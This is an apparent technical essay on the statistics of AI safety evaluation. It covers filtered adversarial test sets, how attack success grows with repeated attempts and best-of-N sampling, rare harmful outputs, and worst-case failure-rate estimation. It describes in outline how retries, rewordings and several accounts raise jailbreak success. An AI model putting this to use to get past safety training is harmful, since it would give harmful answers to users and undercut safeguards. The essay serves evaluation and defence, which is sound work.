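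If a wrong answer counts as a failure, GPT-4o failed on 97.3% of the published questions and o1 on 92.0%. The organisers say these high failure rates are partly by design. The filter removed many questions that models could answer, so 97.3% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-4o fails on expert questions in general.

Among models released after the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 78.4% and GPT-5 on 74.7%. They may be more capable, but they also had two advantages. The filter could not have used them to select questions, and their developers had access to the published questions. Claude 4 Sonnet had the same advantages and still failed on 92.2%, which suggests that the advantages alone do not lower the failure rate much.

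The filter kept questions that models had answered incorrectly, but models sometimes answered these questions correctly later. The organisers attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The effect can be much larger for a system whose failures are mostly random. Suppose the developer of the earlier system, which fails 17% of the time on every input, collects its failures and runs the same system on them again. It fails on only 17% of them, so its measured failure rate on those inputs drops by 83 points even though the system hasn't changed. A developer who uses past failures to judge a new version, as OpenAI does in some of its tests, should therefore run the old version again on the same inputs.

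Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of source model matters. They used 18 language models, all much smaller than today's chatbots, and the test questions for four language tasks. For each source model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that enough of the classifiers answered correctly, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

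One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models were right on 80 to 90% of the full set. On the set filtered against the strongest source model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the ranking varied with the source model. A tested model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it shared an underlying model with the source.

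The filter was also more likely to keep questions with doubtful answers. In two of the tasks, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less about the questions that remained after filtering with a stronger source model. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering against a strong model can therefore produce a test set like D6, where a wrong answer key determines the worst-case risk for every model.

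Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In two of its three rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at about chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. A model that didn't know the answers would still score at chance, so the way the questions were selected must explain why RoBERTa-Large did worse. Phang and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative because they had so few source models to compare. They suggest filtering against several models at once, which would spread the disadvantage across those models but would not remove the ambiguous questions.

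Selection can also favour the source models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept a harmful question only if at least two of five model families refused it. Refusing is the safe response, so this rule may have removed questions on which those families do badly. One way to check is to compare a model used as a filter with other versions from the same family, as *JMedEthicBench* does. Comparing different families is less informative, because they may differ in safety for other reasons.

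### The best attack overall and the best attack on each input

Suppose three attacks each succeed on 20% of inputs, with no overlap. The best single attack succeeds on 20%, but an attacker who can choose the right attack for each input succeeds on 60%.

Let f_j(x) be 1 if attack j succeeds on input x and 0 otherwise, and let E denote the average over inputs. The 20% is the maximum of three averages, max_j E[f_j(x)], and the 60% is the average of a maximum, E[max_j f_j(x)]. The average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages and at most their sum. It equals the maximum of the averages when one attack succeeds on every input where any of the others does, and it equals the sum, as here, when no two attacks succeed on the same input.

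The order can change which model looks safer. Suppose the three attacks all succeed on the same 30% of a second model's inputs. The first model is safer when judged by the best single attack (20% against 30%), but the second is safer when judged by the best attack on each input (30% against 60%).

Which figure is right depends on the attacker. The maximum of the averages suits someone who has to commit to one attack for all inputs. The average of the maximum suits someone who can try all three on each input and recognise a success. Both rules are coherent if the attacks are fixed in advance. The average of the maximum is itself a worst case over a longer list, which contains every plan that assigns one of the attacks to each input. (Replicated Max-ES also takes a maximum before averaging, but over independent draws from different distributions.)

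### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try the same attack again. Let f(x) be the probability that one attempt on input x succeeds. If attempts are independent, the share of inputs on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is

S_N = E[1 − (1 − f(x))^N].

The table compares two invented models, in per cent.

| Attempts per input | Fails 2% of the time on every input | Always fails on 3% of inputs, never on others |
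|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 18 | 3 |
| 100 | 87 | 3 |

The first model is safer against one attempt and less safe against two or more. Its failure rate per attempt does not show this, because S_N also depends on how failures are spread over inputs. If the average rate per attempt is r, S_N can be anywhere from r to 1 − (1 − r)^N, so an evaluator who puts r into the usual formula for repeated trials gets the highest possible value of S_N. For an average of 2% and 100 attempts, the range is from 2% to 87%.

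*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how far real models can move within this range. It tested five small models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 undisguised harmful queries. Each model first answered each query once, always choosing the most probable next word. It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query. The figures are the percentages of queries that received at least one harmful answer.

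| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rate in both columns, so more attempts do not always change the order.

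### Predicting the rate for many attempts

Making thousands of attempts on every input takes a lot of compute. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict the result from fewer attempts.

A simple approach is to measure the success rate on each query and put it into the formula for S_N. This fails for queries with no successes so far, because it predicts that they will never have one. Suppose each attempt on a query succeeds with probability 0.5%. The chance of no success in 100 attempts is 61%, yet the chance of at least one in 1,000 is over 99%.

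Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities of the queries follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, a and b, to the number of successes on each query. For large N, the share of queries that resist every attempt is then roughly proportional to N^(−a). If the tester already knows the share that resisted n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

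share resisting N attempts ≈ (share resisting n attempts) × (n/N)^a.

When a = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of queries that resist every attempt by about 0.4. If 30% of queries resist 100 attempts, about 12% should resist 1,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful queries, using all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per query, they predicted the percentage of queries on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. In one case, the true figure was 75.2%, their prediction was 74.3% and the simple approach gave 63.4%. Their largest error was about six points. With only 40 queries, the mean error rose to 2.9 points.

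The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of queries. In three examples based on 200 attempts per query, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the method is inherently pessimistic at much larger budgets. Under a beta distribution, every query has some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as the budget grows. The method therefore can't describe a model that always fails on 3% of inputs and never on the rest. The fitted parameters also apply only to the chosen set of queries, as Feng and colleagues point out, and the formula assumes that an attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts.

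The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer on 63% of queries after 1,000 attempts, even if the model never fails. In one of the 12 combinations, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one judge. With the same attack and model, it was 88.0% according to the other judge. Testers should have people check a sample of the flagged answers before reporting a rate for many attempts.

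### Estimating very rare harmful answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a different method, *importance sampling*, to reduce the number of samples. The tester samples answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer y is weighted by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the altered one. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is the average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero.

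Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain the answer, which gives the correct estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

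On the same 313 queries, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and gave similar estimates. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. It left out queries with no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, and even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The tester also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

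The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one query to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.02% for the original wording and 45% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. An attacker who rewords a request may therefore succeed much sooner than one who repeats it exactly, so an estimate based on exact repetition would understate the danger.

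Next they tried to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share s of queries has a probability of harm above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. They estimated s from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst case among the other 70% fairly accurately. But a random split would put rewordings of the same query in both parts, which makes prediction easier than for queries on new subjects.

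### Routing requests at random between two models

Sending each request to one of two models at random can lower the worst-case risk. In the earlier hedging example, each model failed on 16% of inputs from a different distribution, and random assignment halved the worst-case risk to 8%.

This works only if the attacker gets one attempt. Suppose each model fails every time on its vulnerable inputs, the attacker can resend a request, and the product picks a model again for each attempt. Each attempt on a vulnerable input then succeeds with probability one half. The failure rate on D1 is 8% after one attempt, 12% after two and 15.5% after five, by which point the benefit has almost disappeared.

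Routing can make the product less safe than either model alone. Suppose each model fails on a different 16% of the inputs in D1, however often the attacker tries. With random routing, the failure rate starts at 16% and rises to 31% after five attempts, because the attacker can exploit the weaknesses of both models.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), cited by Fadina and colleagues, analysed when a random decision carries less risk than any fixed one. Here, choosing a model at random helps only if the attacker has to commit to an input before the product picks the model, and each retry makes the product pick again. Permanently assigning each user to one model would stop an attacker from reaching the other model by repeating a request from the same account, but an attacker with several accounts could still reach both.

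### Stating the number of attempts

A published attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. For example, when OpenAI counts a single unsafe answer in n attempts as a failure, the resulting rate is S_n, not a rate per attempt. To compare OpenAI's figures for prompt injections and cybersecurity jailbreaks, a reader needs to know how many attempts each one allows and how the attacks differ.

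A failure rate for a single number of attempts doesn't show how the rate grows as an attacker keeps trying. A rate of 18% after ten attempts could come from a model that fails 2% of the time on every input, or from one that always fails on 18% of inputs and never on the others. After 100 attempts, the first model's rate would be 87% and the second's would still be 18%. A developer who publishes the rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts lets readers tell these models apart. The developer should also say whether each attempt repeats the same text, uses a new wording or is a whole conversation, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier answers.

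Some existing tests contain the necessary data. Anthropic's test on covert influence campaigns had 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios, so the company could report both the share of conversations that failed and the share of scenarios with at least one failed conversation. If 16 of the 160 conversations failed, the failures could be spread over all 16 scenarios or confined to two.

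## Estimating the summaries from limited samples

The failure rates in a summary are estimates from finite test sets. Their sampling errors cancel out in the long run in an average, but not in a maximum, because the maximum tends to select a test set whose estimated failure rate is too high by chance.

### Why the highest measured rate is too high

Suppose a system fails on exactly 5% of inputs from each of 20 test distributions, and the evaluator draws 100 inputs from each. Most samples then contain between two and eight failures. The highest of the 20 measured rates is about 9.4% on average, nearly twice the true worst-case risk. Even with 1,000 inputs per sample, the highest measured rate averages about 6.3%.

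*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a short proof that the bias is never downward. The highest measured rate is at least as high as the measured rate on the truly worst distribution, which is correct on average. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, adds that the bias is zero only if the truly worst distribution is certain to have the highest measured rate. The bias is at most the square root of (n − 1)/n times the summed variances of the measured rates. In the example, this limit is 9.5 percentage points and the actual bias is 4.4.

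The bias shrinks when one distribution's failure rate is well above the rest. If one of the 20 true rates is 10% and the rest are 5%, the highest measured rate averages 11.0%, only one percentage point too high. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulated medical trials, where researchers search the data for a group of patients whom the treatment harms. The uncorrected estimate overstated the harm ratio by only 10% when there was a real effect, but by much more when there was barely any.

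### When the worst distribution is missing

The measured maximum can also be far too low. If nobody had tested model A on D5, its worst-case risk would appear to be 4% instead of 30%, and testing it on more inputs from D1 to D4 would not correct this.

The same problem affects expected shortfall when the tested distributions are a sample from a longer list. Suppose a system has a failure rate of 30% on 10 of 100 equally weighted distributions and 2% on the others, so its expected shortfall at α = 0.1 is 30%. An evaluator who tests 10 distributions chosen at random has a 33% chance of missing all 10 with high failure rates. Even if she measures each rate perfectly, her estimate of the expected shortfall averages only about 21%.

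*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out, for a leaderboard of AI agents covering nine benchmarks, that adding tasks to a benchmark averages out differences between tasks but not between benchmarks, which requires adding more benchmarks. When the data barely cover a comparison, a statistical model can still produce a figure for it, but that figure comes mainly from the model's assumptions.

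### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

An evaluator can remove the effect of lucky and unlucky draws by splitting each test set:

- Use one half of the inputs to find the set with the highest failure rate.
- Discard that rate and measure the chosen set again on the other half.
- Optionally, swap the halves, repeat and average the two results, which reduces the noise.

If all 20 true rates are 5%, the split estimate averages 5%. If one rate is 10% and the rest are 5%, however, 50 inputs per set are too few to identify the worst set reliably. The evaluator picks it only 37% of the time, and her estimate averages 6.8%, which is more than three points too low. The uncorrected maximum was one point too high.

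Van Hasselt proves that such estimates are never too high on average and that their error can exceed the bias they were meant to remove. In an example he recounts, an algorithm's true error rate was 50%. Taking the best result over many settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and repeated splitting gave 54.2%. No method is unbiased for every set of true rates under the usual statistical models.

Underestimating the maximum is cautious when high values are good, as with the accuracy of a tuned algorithm, but dangerous when the values are failure rates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the value of the truly best option from the value of the option that the experimenter selected, which is easily confused with it. Splitting the sample gives an unbiased estimate for the selected test set, whose failure rate can't be higher than the worst-case risk. The method is therefore good for showing that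 a system is unsafe on some test set, but poorly suited to showing that it is safe on all of them.

### No failures in 300 inputs

A system that fails on none of 300 inputs may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% at r = 0.99%. The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. When there are no failures on m inputs, 3/m is a good approximation to this upper bound.

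Suppose she wants a bound for each of 20 sets, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds are correct. She can divide the 5% error probability equally among them, allowing 0.25% for each (the Bonferroni correction). Solving (1 − r)^300 = 0.0025 gives r = 1.98%, so 300 inputs without a failure now support a bound of only about 2%. Restoring the 1% bound takes 597 inputs per set, again without a failure.

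She doesn't need this correction if her only claim is an upper limit on the worst-case risk. She can calculate an ordinary 95% upper bound for each set and report the highest of the 20. That figure is too low only if the bound for the set with the highest true risk is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. If all 20 sets of 300 inputs show no failures, she can therefore put the worst-case risk at no more than 1%. She needs the 2% bound when she makes separate claims about the sets, for example that the clean ones are safe even though others are not.

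Claims that a system is dangerous on at least one distribution do need a correction for multiple comparisons. A set with 10 failures in 100 has an uncorrected 95% lower bound of about 5.5%. In the earlier example, where every true rate is 5%, 44% of evaluations have at least one set with 10 or more failures. Without a correction, the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the worst-case risk is above 5%.

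The usual error bar, plus or minus 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m), has zero width for a set without failures, so it is useless there. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, uses the Wilson interval instead. With no failures in 300 inputs, the 90% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.89%, and its upper end is close to the exact upper bound of 0.99%.

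### Repeated runs are not new inputs

All these calculations assume independent inputs. AI agents often attempt each task several times, and an evaluator who counts every attempt as a new task will be overconfident. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks and an average score of 48.25%. The standard error is 2.5 points if the 400 runs are treated as independent, but 7.3 points after allowing for differences between tasks. More runs per task would reduce the smaller figure towards zero, but the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks would remain.

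The same mistake would affect the zero-failure bound. If an evaluator runs 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures, she has 30 independent prompts, not 300, so the 95% bound on the share of prompts that the system *always* fails is about 10%.

### Shrinking the rates towards each other

A hierarchical model treats the true rates as draws from a common distribution and uses all the test sets to estimate each one. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe a version with a beta distribution. Applied to failures, if set i has x_i failures in m_i inputs, the estimated rate is

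(x_i + a) / (m_i + a + b).

The estimate is the same as if the evaluator had added a + b imaginary inputs to every set, a of them failures. In practice, the evaluator estimates a and b from the data. With a = 5 and b = 95, a set with 9 failures in 100 gets an estimate of 7% instead of 9%. This removes much of the upward bias if the true rates are close to 5%.

The formula also shrinks the estimate for a genuine outlier. A set with 30 failures in 100 gets an estimate of 17.5%, while a set with 3 failures in 10 gets only 7.3%, because the imaginary inputs outnumber its real ones by ten to one. Estimates for small sets shrink the most, and an evaluator may have few inputs for the rare uses that worry her. Estimating a and b from the data helps, since widely differing rates lead to less shrinkage, but one outlier among many similar sets may have little effect on those estimates.

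Longjohn and colleagues unintentionally show how much the assumptions can matter. They simulated two models taking three tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models got exactly half the questions right on the two large tests, but on the small one model B got 115 right and model A got 100. The simulation was set up so that B was truly better, by 2.5 points on the small test. They first used the bootstrap, which redraws questions at random from each test many times and recalculates the average. It gave a 95% interval for A's lead of −5.9 to +1.0 points, which did not show which model was better. The hierarchical model gave −2.1 to −0.3, correctly favouring B. But its assumptions already put B ahead by 2.5 points and carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per test. They favoured B even on the large tests, where the two models had identical results.

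It is sensible to fit the model both with and without sharing information across test sets, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did across five laboratory tasks when estimating success rates. It then chose the model that best predicted held-out data. This check favours models that predict typical cases well, so an evaluator concerned with outliers should also publish the raw counts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions, which could place a few test sets with high failure rates in a separate cluster, although a handful of sets is little evidence that such a cluster exists.

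Another way to share information between tasks is to combine automatic scores with a smaller number of trusted labels, as *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) does. This method uses similarities between tasks to gain precision, but its intervals remain valid if the tasks are dissimilar. That makes it safer than shrinkage for a release decision, provided that the labels are correct.

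### Testing a large number of groups

The number of test distributions grows quickly when an evaluator combines attributes. Ten binary attributes of users, such as sex or whether they have had a stroke, define 1,024 groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs an auditor needs to discover that a model treats some groups differently.

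They define a group's *gap* as the distance between its rate and the weighted average over all G groups. The *maximum gap* is the largest of these, and the *CVaR gap* is their expected shortfall at tail share α. They write the tail share as 1 − α, but the formulas below use α. The test has to distinguish a gap of zero from one of at least ε, with a small probability of error. The sample sizes below leave out constant factors.

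| Quantity tested | Sampling | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap, equal groups | At random | At least G/ε² |
| CVaR gap | At random, with group frequencies set by the auditor | At most √G/(αε²) + G^(1/3)/(α²ε⁴) |
| CVaR gap, equal groups | At random | At least (1 − α)²√G/(√α ε²) |
| CVaR gap | Auditor picks groups, then samples within them | At most 1/(α²ε⁴) |

The sample needed for the maximum gap grows in proportion to the number of groups, because any one of them might be the single bad group. The sample needed for the CVaR gap grows with the square root of that number, or not at all. If the weights are unequal, the √G in the second row shrinks by an amount that depends on how evenly they are spread.

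The CVaR test estimates the variance of the groups' failure rates without estimating the individual rates. This variance is the weighted average of the squared rates minus the square of the average rate. It is zero if all groups have the same rate and at least αε² if the CVaR gap is ε or more, so the auditor compares her estimate with αε²/2. Estimating a squared rate requires two inputs from the same group. Among n random inputs there are about n²/(2G) such pairs, which is why the sample has to grow with √G. An auditor who can pick groups directly can draw two inputs from each chosen group, so every input belongs to a pair.

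For that last method, she must be able to get two inputs from any group she picks, and no group's weight may exceed a small constant times ε⁴. Even if the constant were 1, a gap of 10 points (ε = 0.1) would require at least 10,000 equally weighted groups. All the results assume a finite list of groups and yes-or-no outcomes.

The auditor can no longer be sure that no single group is much worse off. Suppose one of 1,000 equal groups has a gap of about 50 points and the rest have almost none. At α = 0.1, the CVaR gap is an average over the 100 groups with the largest gaps, so it is only about half a point. The CVaR gap never exceeds the maximum gap, so a large CVaR gap means that some group has a large gap, but passing the test doesn't rule this out. The test may also give either answer when the CVaR gap is between zero and ε, and a model that fails on half of all inputs in every group has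 no gap.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues simulated 1,024 groups of equal size. A random fifth had a rate of 5%, and the rest had 50%. Picking groups directly gave almost perfect detection with 100 inputs, and no other method matched this even with 1,500. The simulation is an easy case for the CVaR test because about 200 groups differ from the rest. An auditor who took two inputs from each of 50 groups would have only a 5% chance of sampling any particular group.

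A typical list of test sets may be too short to benefit from these savings. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the last bound in the table is a million inputs, which is below G/ε² only when there are more than 10,000 groups. The bounds are for the least favourable case, so a test may need far fewer inputs in practice. For 20 test sets, measuring every rate is still simpler, and it shows which test set has a high failure rate.

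### Dropping scenarios that cannot be the worst

Banks have the same estimation problem when they calculate a coherent risk measure by simulation, because it is the largest expected loss over several scenarios. Lesnevski, Nelson and Staum (2004), in *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures*, save samples by abandoning scenarios that are clearly not the worst. The user first chooses the width of the confidence interval and how often it may miss on each side. The procedure then has four steps:

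- Draw a first batch of samples from every scenario and calculate each mean and standard deviation.
- Drop every scenario whose mean is so far below another's that it is very unlikely to be the worst.
- Draw more samples from the remaining scenarios, with larger samples where the results vary more.
- Take the highest mean and put the interval around it.

Suppose the first batch for model A has 100 inputs from each distribution and the measured rates match the true ones. If the evaluator accepts a 1% chance of wrongly dropping the worst distribution, she can drop D4 if its rate is more than about 14 points below D5's. It is 26 points below, and the rates for D1 to D3 are lower still, so she can use the rest of her budget on D5. For model B, all five rates are 8%, so she can't safely drop any distribution.

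The lower side of the interval needs a correction for the number of scenarios, because any scenario's estimated mean might be too high by chance. The upper side only needs to allow for the possibility of having dropped the true worst scenario by mistake. Lesnevski and colleagues let users set a stricter error limit on the upper side, because underestimating a risk may be worse than overestimating it.

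The method was tested on the price of a financial option under 64 scenarios for how three share prices move together. The older procedure, which does no screening, needed 4.5 to 43 times as many samples as a version that screens repeatedly. The saving was greatest when the user wanted a narrow interval with high confidence. A version that screens only once was less dependable. When its first batch was too large, it used about three times as many samples as the older procedure, because it had already taken them from scenarios that it then dropped.

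Lesnevski, Nelson and Staum (2007), in *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios*, stress that only the size of the maximum matters when estimating these risk measures, not which scenario attains it. Engineers who want to repair a system need to know both. Their later paper, *An adaptive procedure for estimating coherent risk measures based on generalized scenarios*, presents a procedure that stays efficient when the scenarios differ widely, and examines the effect of non-normal data.

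Assuming normality causes serious problems when failures are rare. A distribution with a true failure rate of 2% shows no failures in 100 inputs 13% of the time. Its measured standard deviation is then zero, so the procedure treats its rate as known exactly and may drop it too early. An evaluator should use exact binomial bounds when screening. If she also wants expected shortfall, she must keep enough distributions to fill the tail.

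*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The method stops repeating questions on which a model's behaviour is already consistent and concentrates on those where results vary. This saves effort when estimating overall performance, but a rare failure can look like consistent success after a few runs.

### Comparing the three summaries

The table uses the earlier example of 20 test sets, each with 100 inputs and a true failure rate of 5%. Expected shortfall is taken at α = 0.2, so it is the average failure rate on the four worst sets. The last column shows how much each summary increases, ignoring sampling error, if a wrong answer key raises the measured rate on one set from 5% to 40%.

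| Summary | Average estimate (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Increase from one bad answer key (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | 5.0 | 0.49 | 1.75 |
| Expected shortfall | 8.0 | 0.88 | 8.75 |
| Maximum | 9.4 | 1.45 | 35 |

Expected shortfall is between the average and the maximum in every column, but here its bias is much closer to that of the maximum. Averaging four sets reduces the noise, but the evaluator still chose those sets for their high measured rates. The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because redrawing the inputs adds a second round of noise and raises the maximum further on average.

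When one distribution really is much worse than the others, the measured maximum is less biased but noisier. If the true rate on one of the 20 sets is 30%, the maximum has almost no bias, but its standard deviation rises to 4.6 points, while that of the average is still about 0.5. The evaluator can reduce this noise by adding inputs to that set alone.

The average has a further advantage when an evaluator compares two models on the same inputs. The models tend to fail on the same inputs, so the difference between their averages is less noisy than it would be with independent samples. Longjohn and colleagues calculate that if the two averages are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70% of its value for independent samples.

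If the tested distributions are only a sample from a larger population, the tail is even harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in an estimated distribution of losses, which limits the errors of many risk measures at once. For losses between 0 and 1, the limit for expected shortfall is 1/α times the limit for the mean. With 10,000 independent losses and 95% confidence, their formula gives limits of about 3 percentage points for the mean and 29 for expected shortfall at α = 0.1. With 20 losses, the limit for the mean is about 65 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

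*Estimating Expected Shortfall with Stochastic Kriging* (Liu and Staum, 2009) describes how simulating a bank's expected shortfall involves both kinds of sampling. An outer simulation draws the scenarios, and an inner one estimates the loss in each. Liu and Staum use results from some scenarios to help estimate losses in others, which needs fewer inner samples but, like shrinkage, relies on the scenarios being related.

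A grading error can also hide failures. If an error in the answer key for D5 caused all of model A's bad answers to pass, the model's measured worst-case risk would fall from 30% to 4% and its average from 7.6% to 1.6%. Evaluators tend to recheck the set with the highest failure rate, but they should also check a sample of passed answers from the sets with low measured failure rates.
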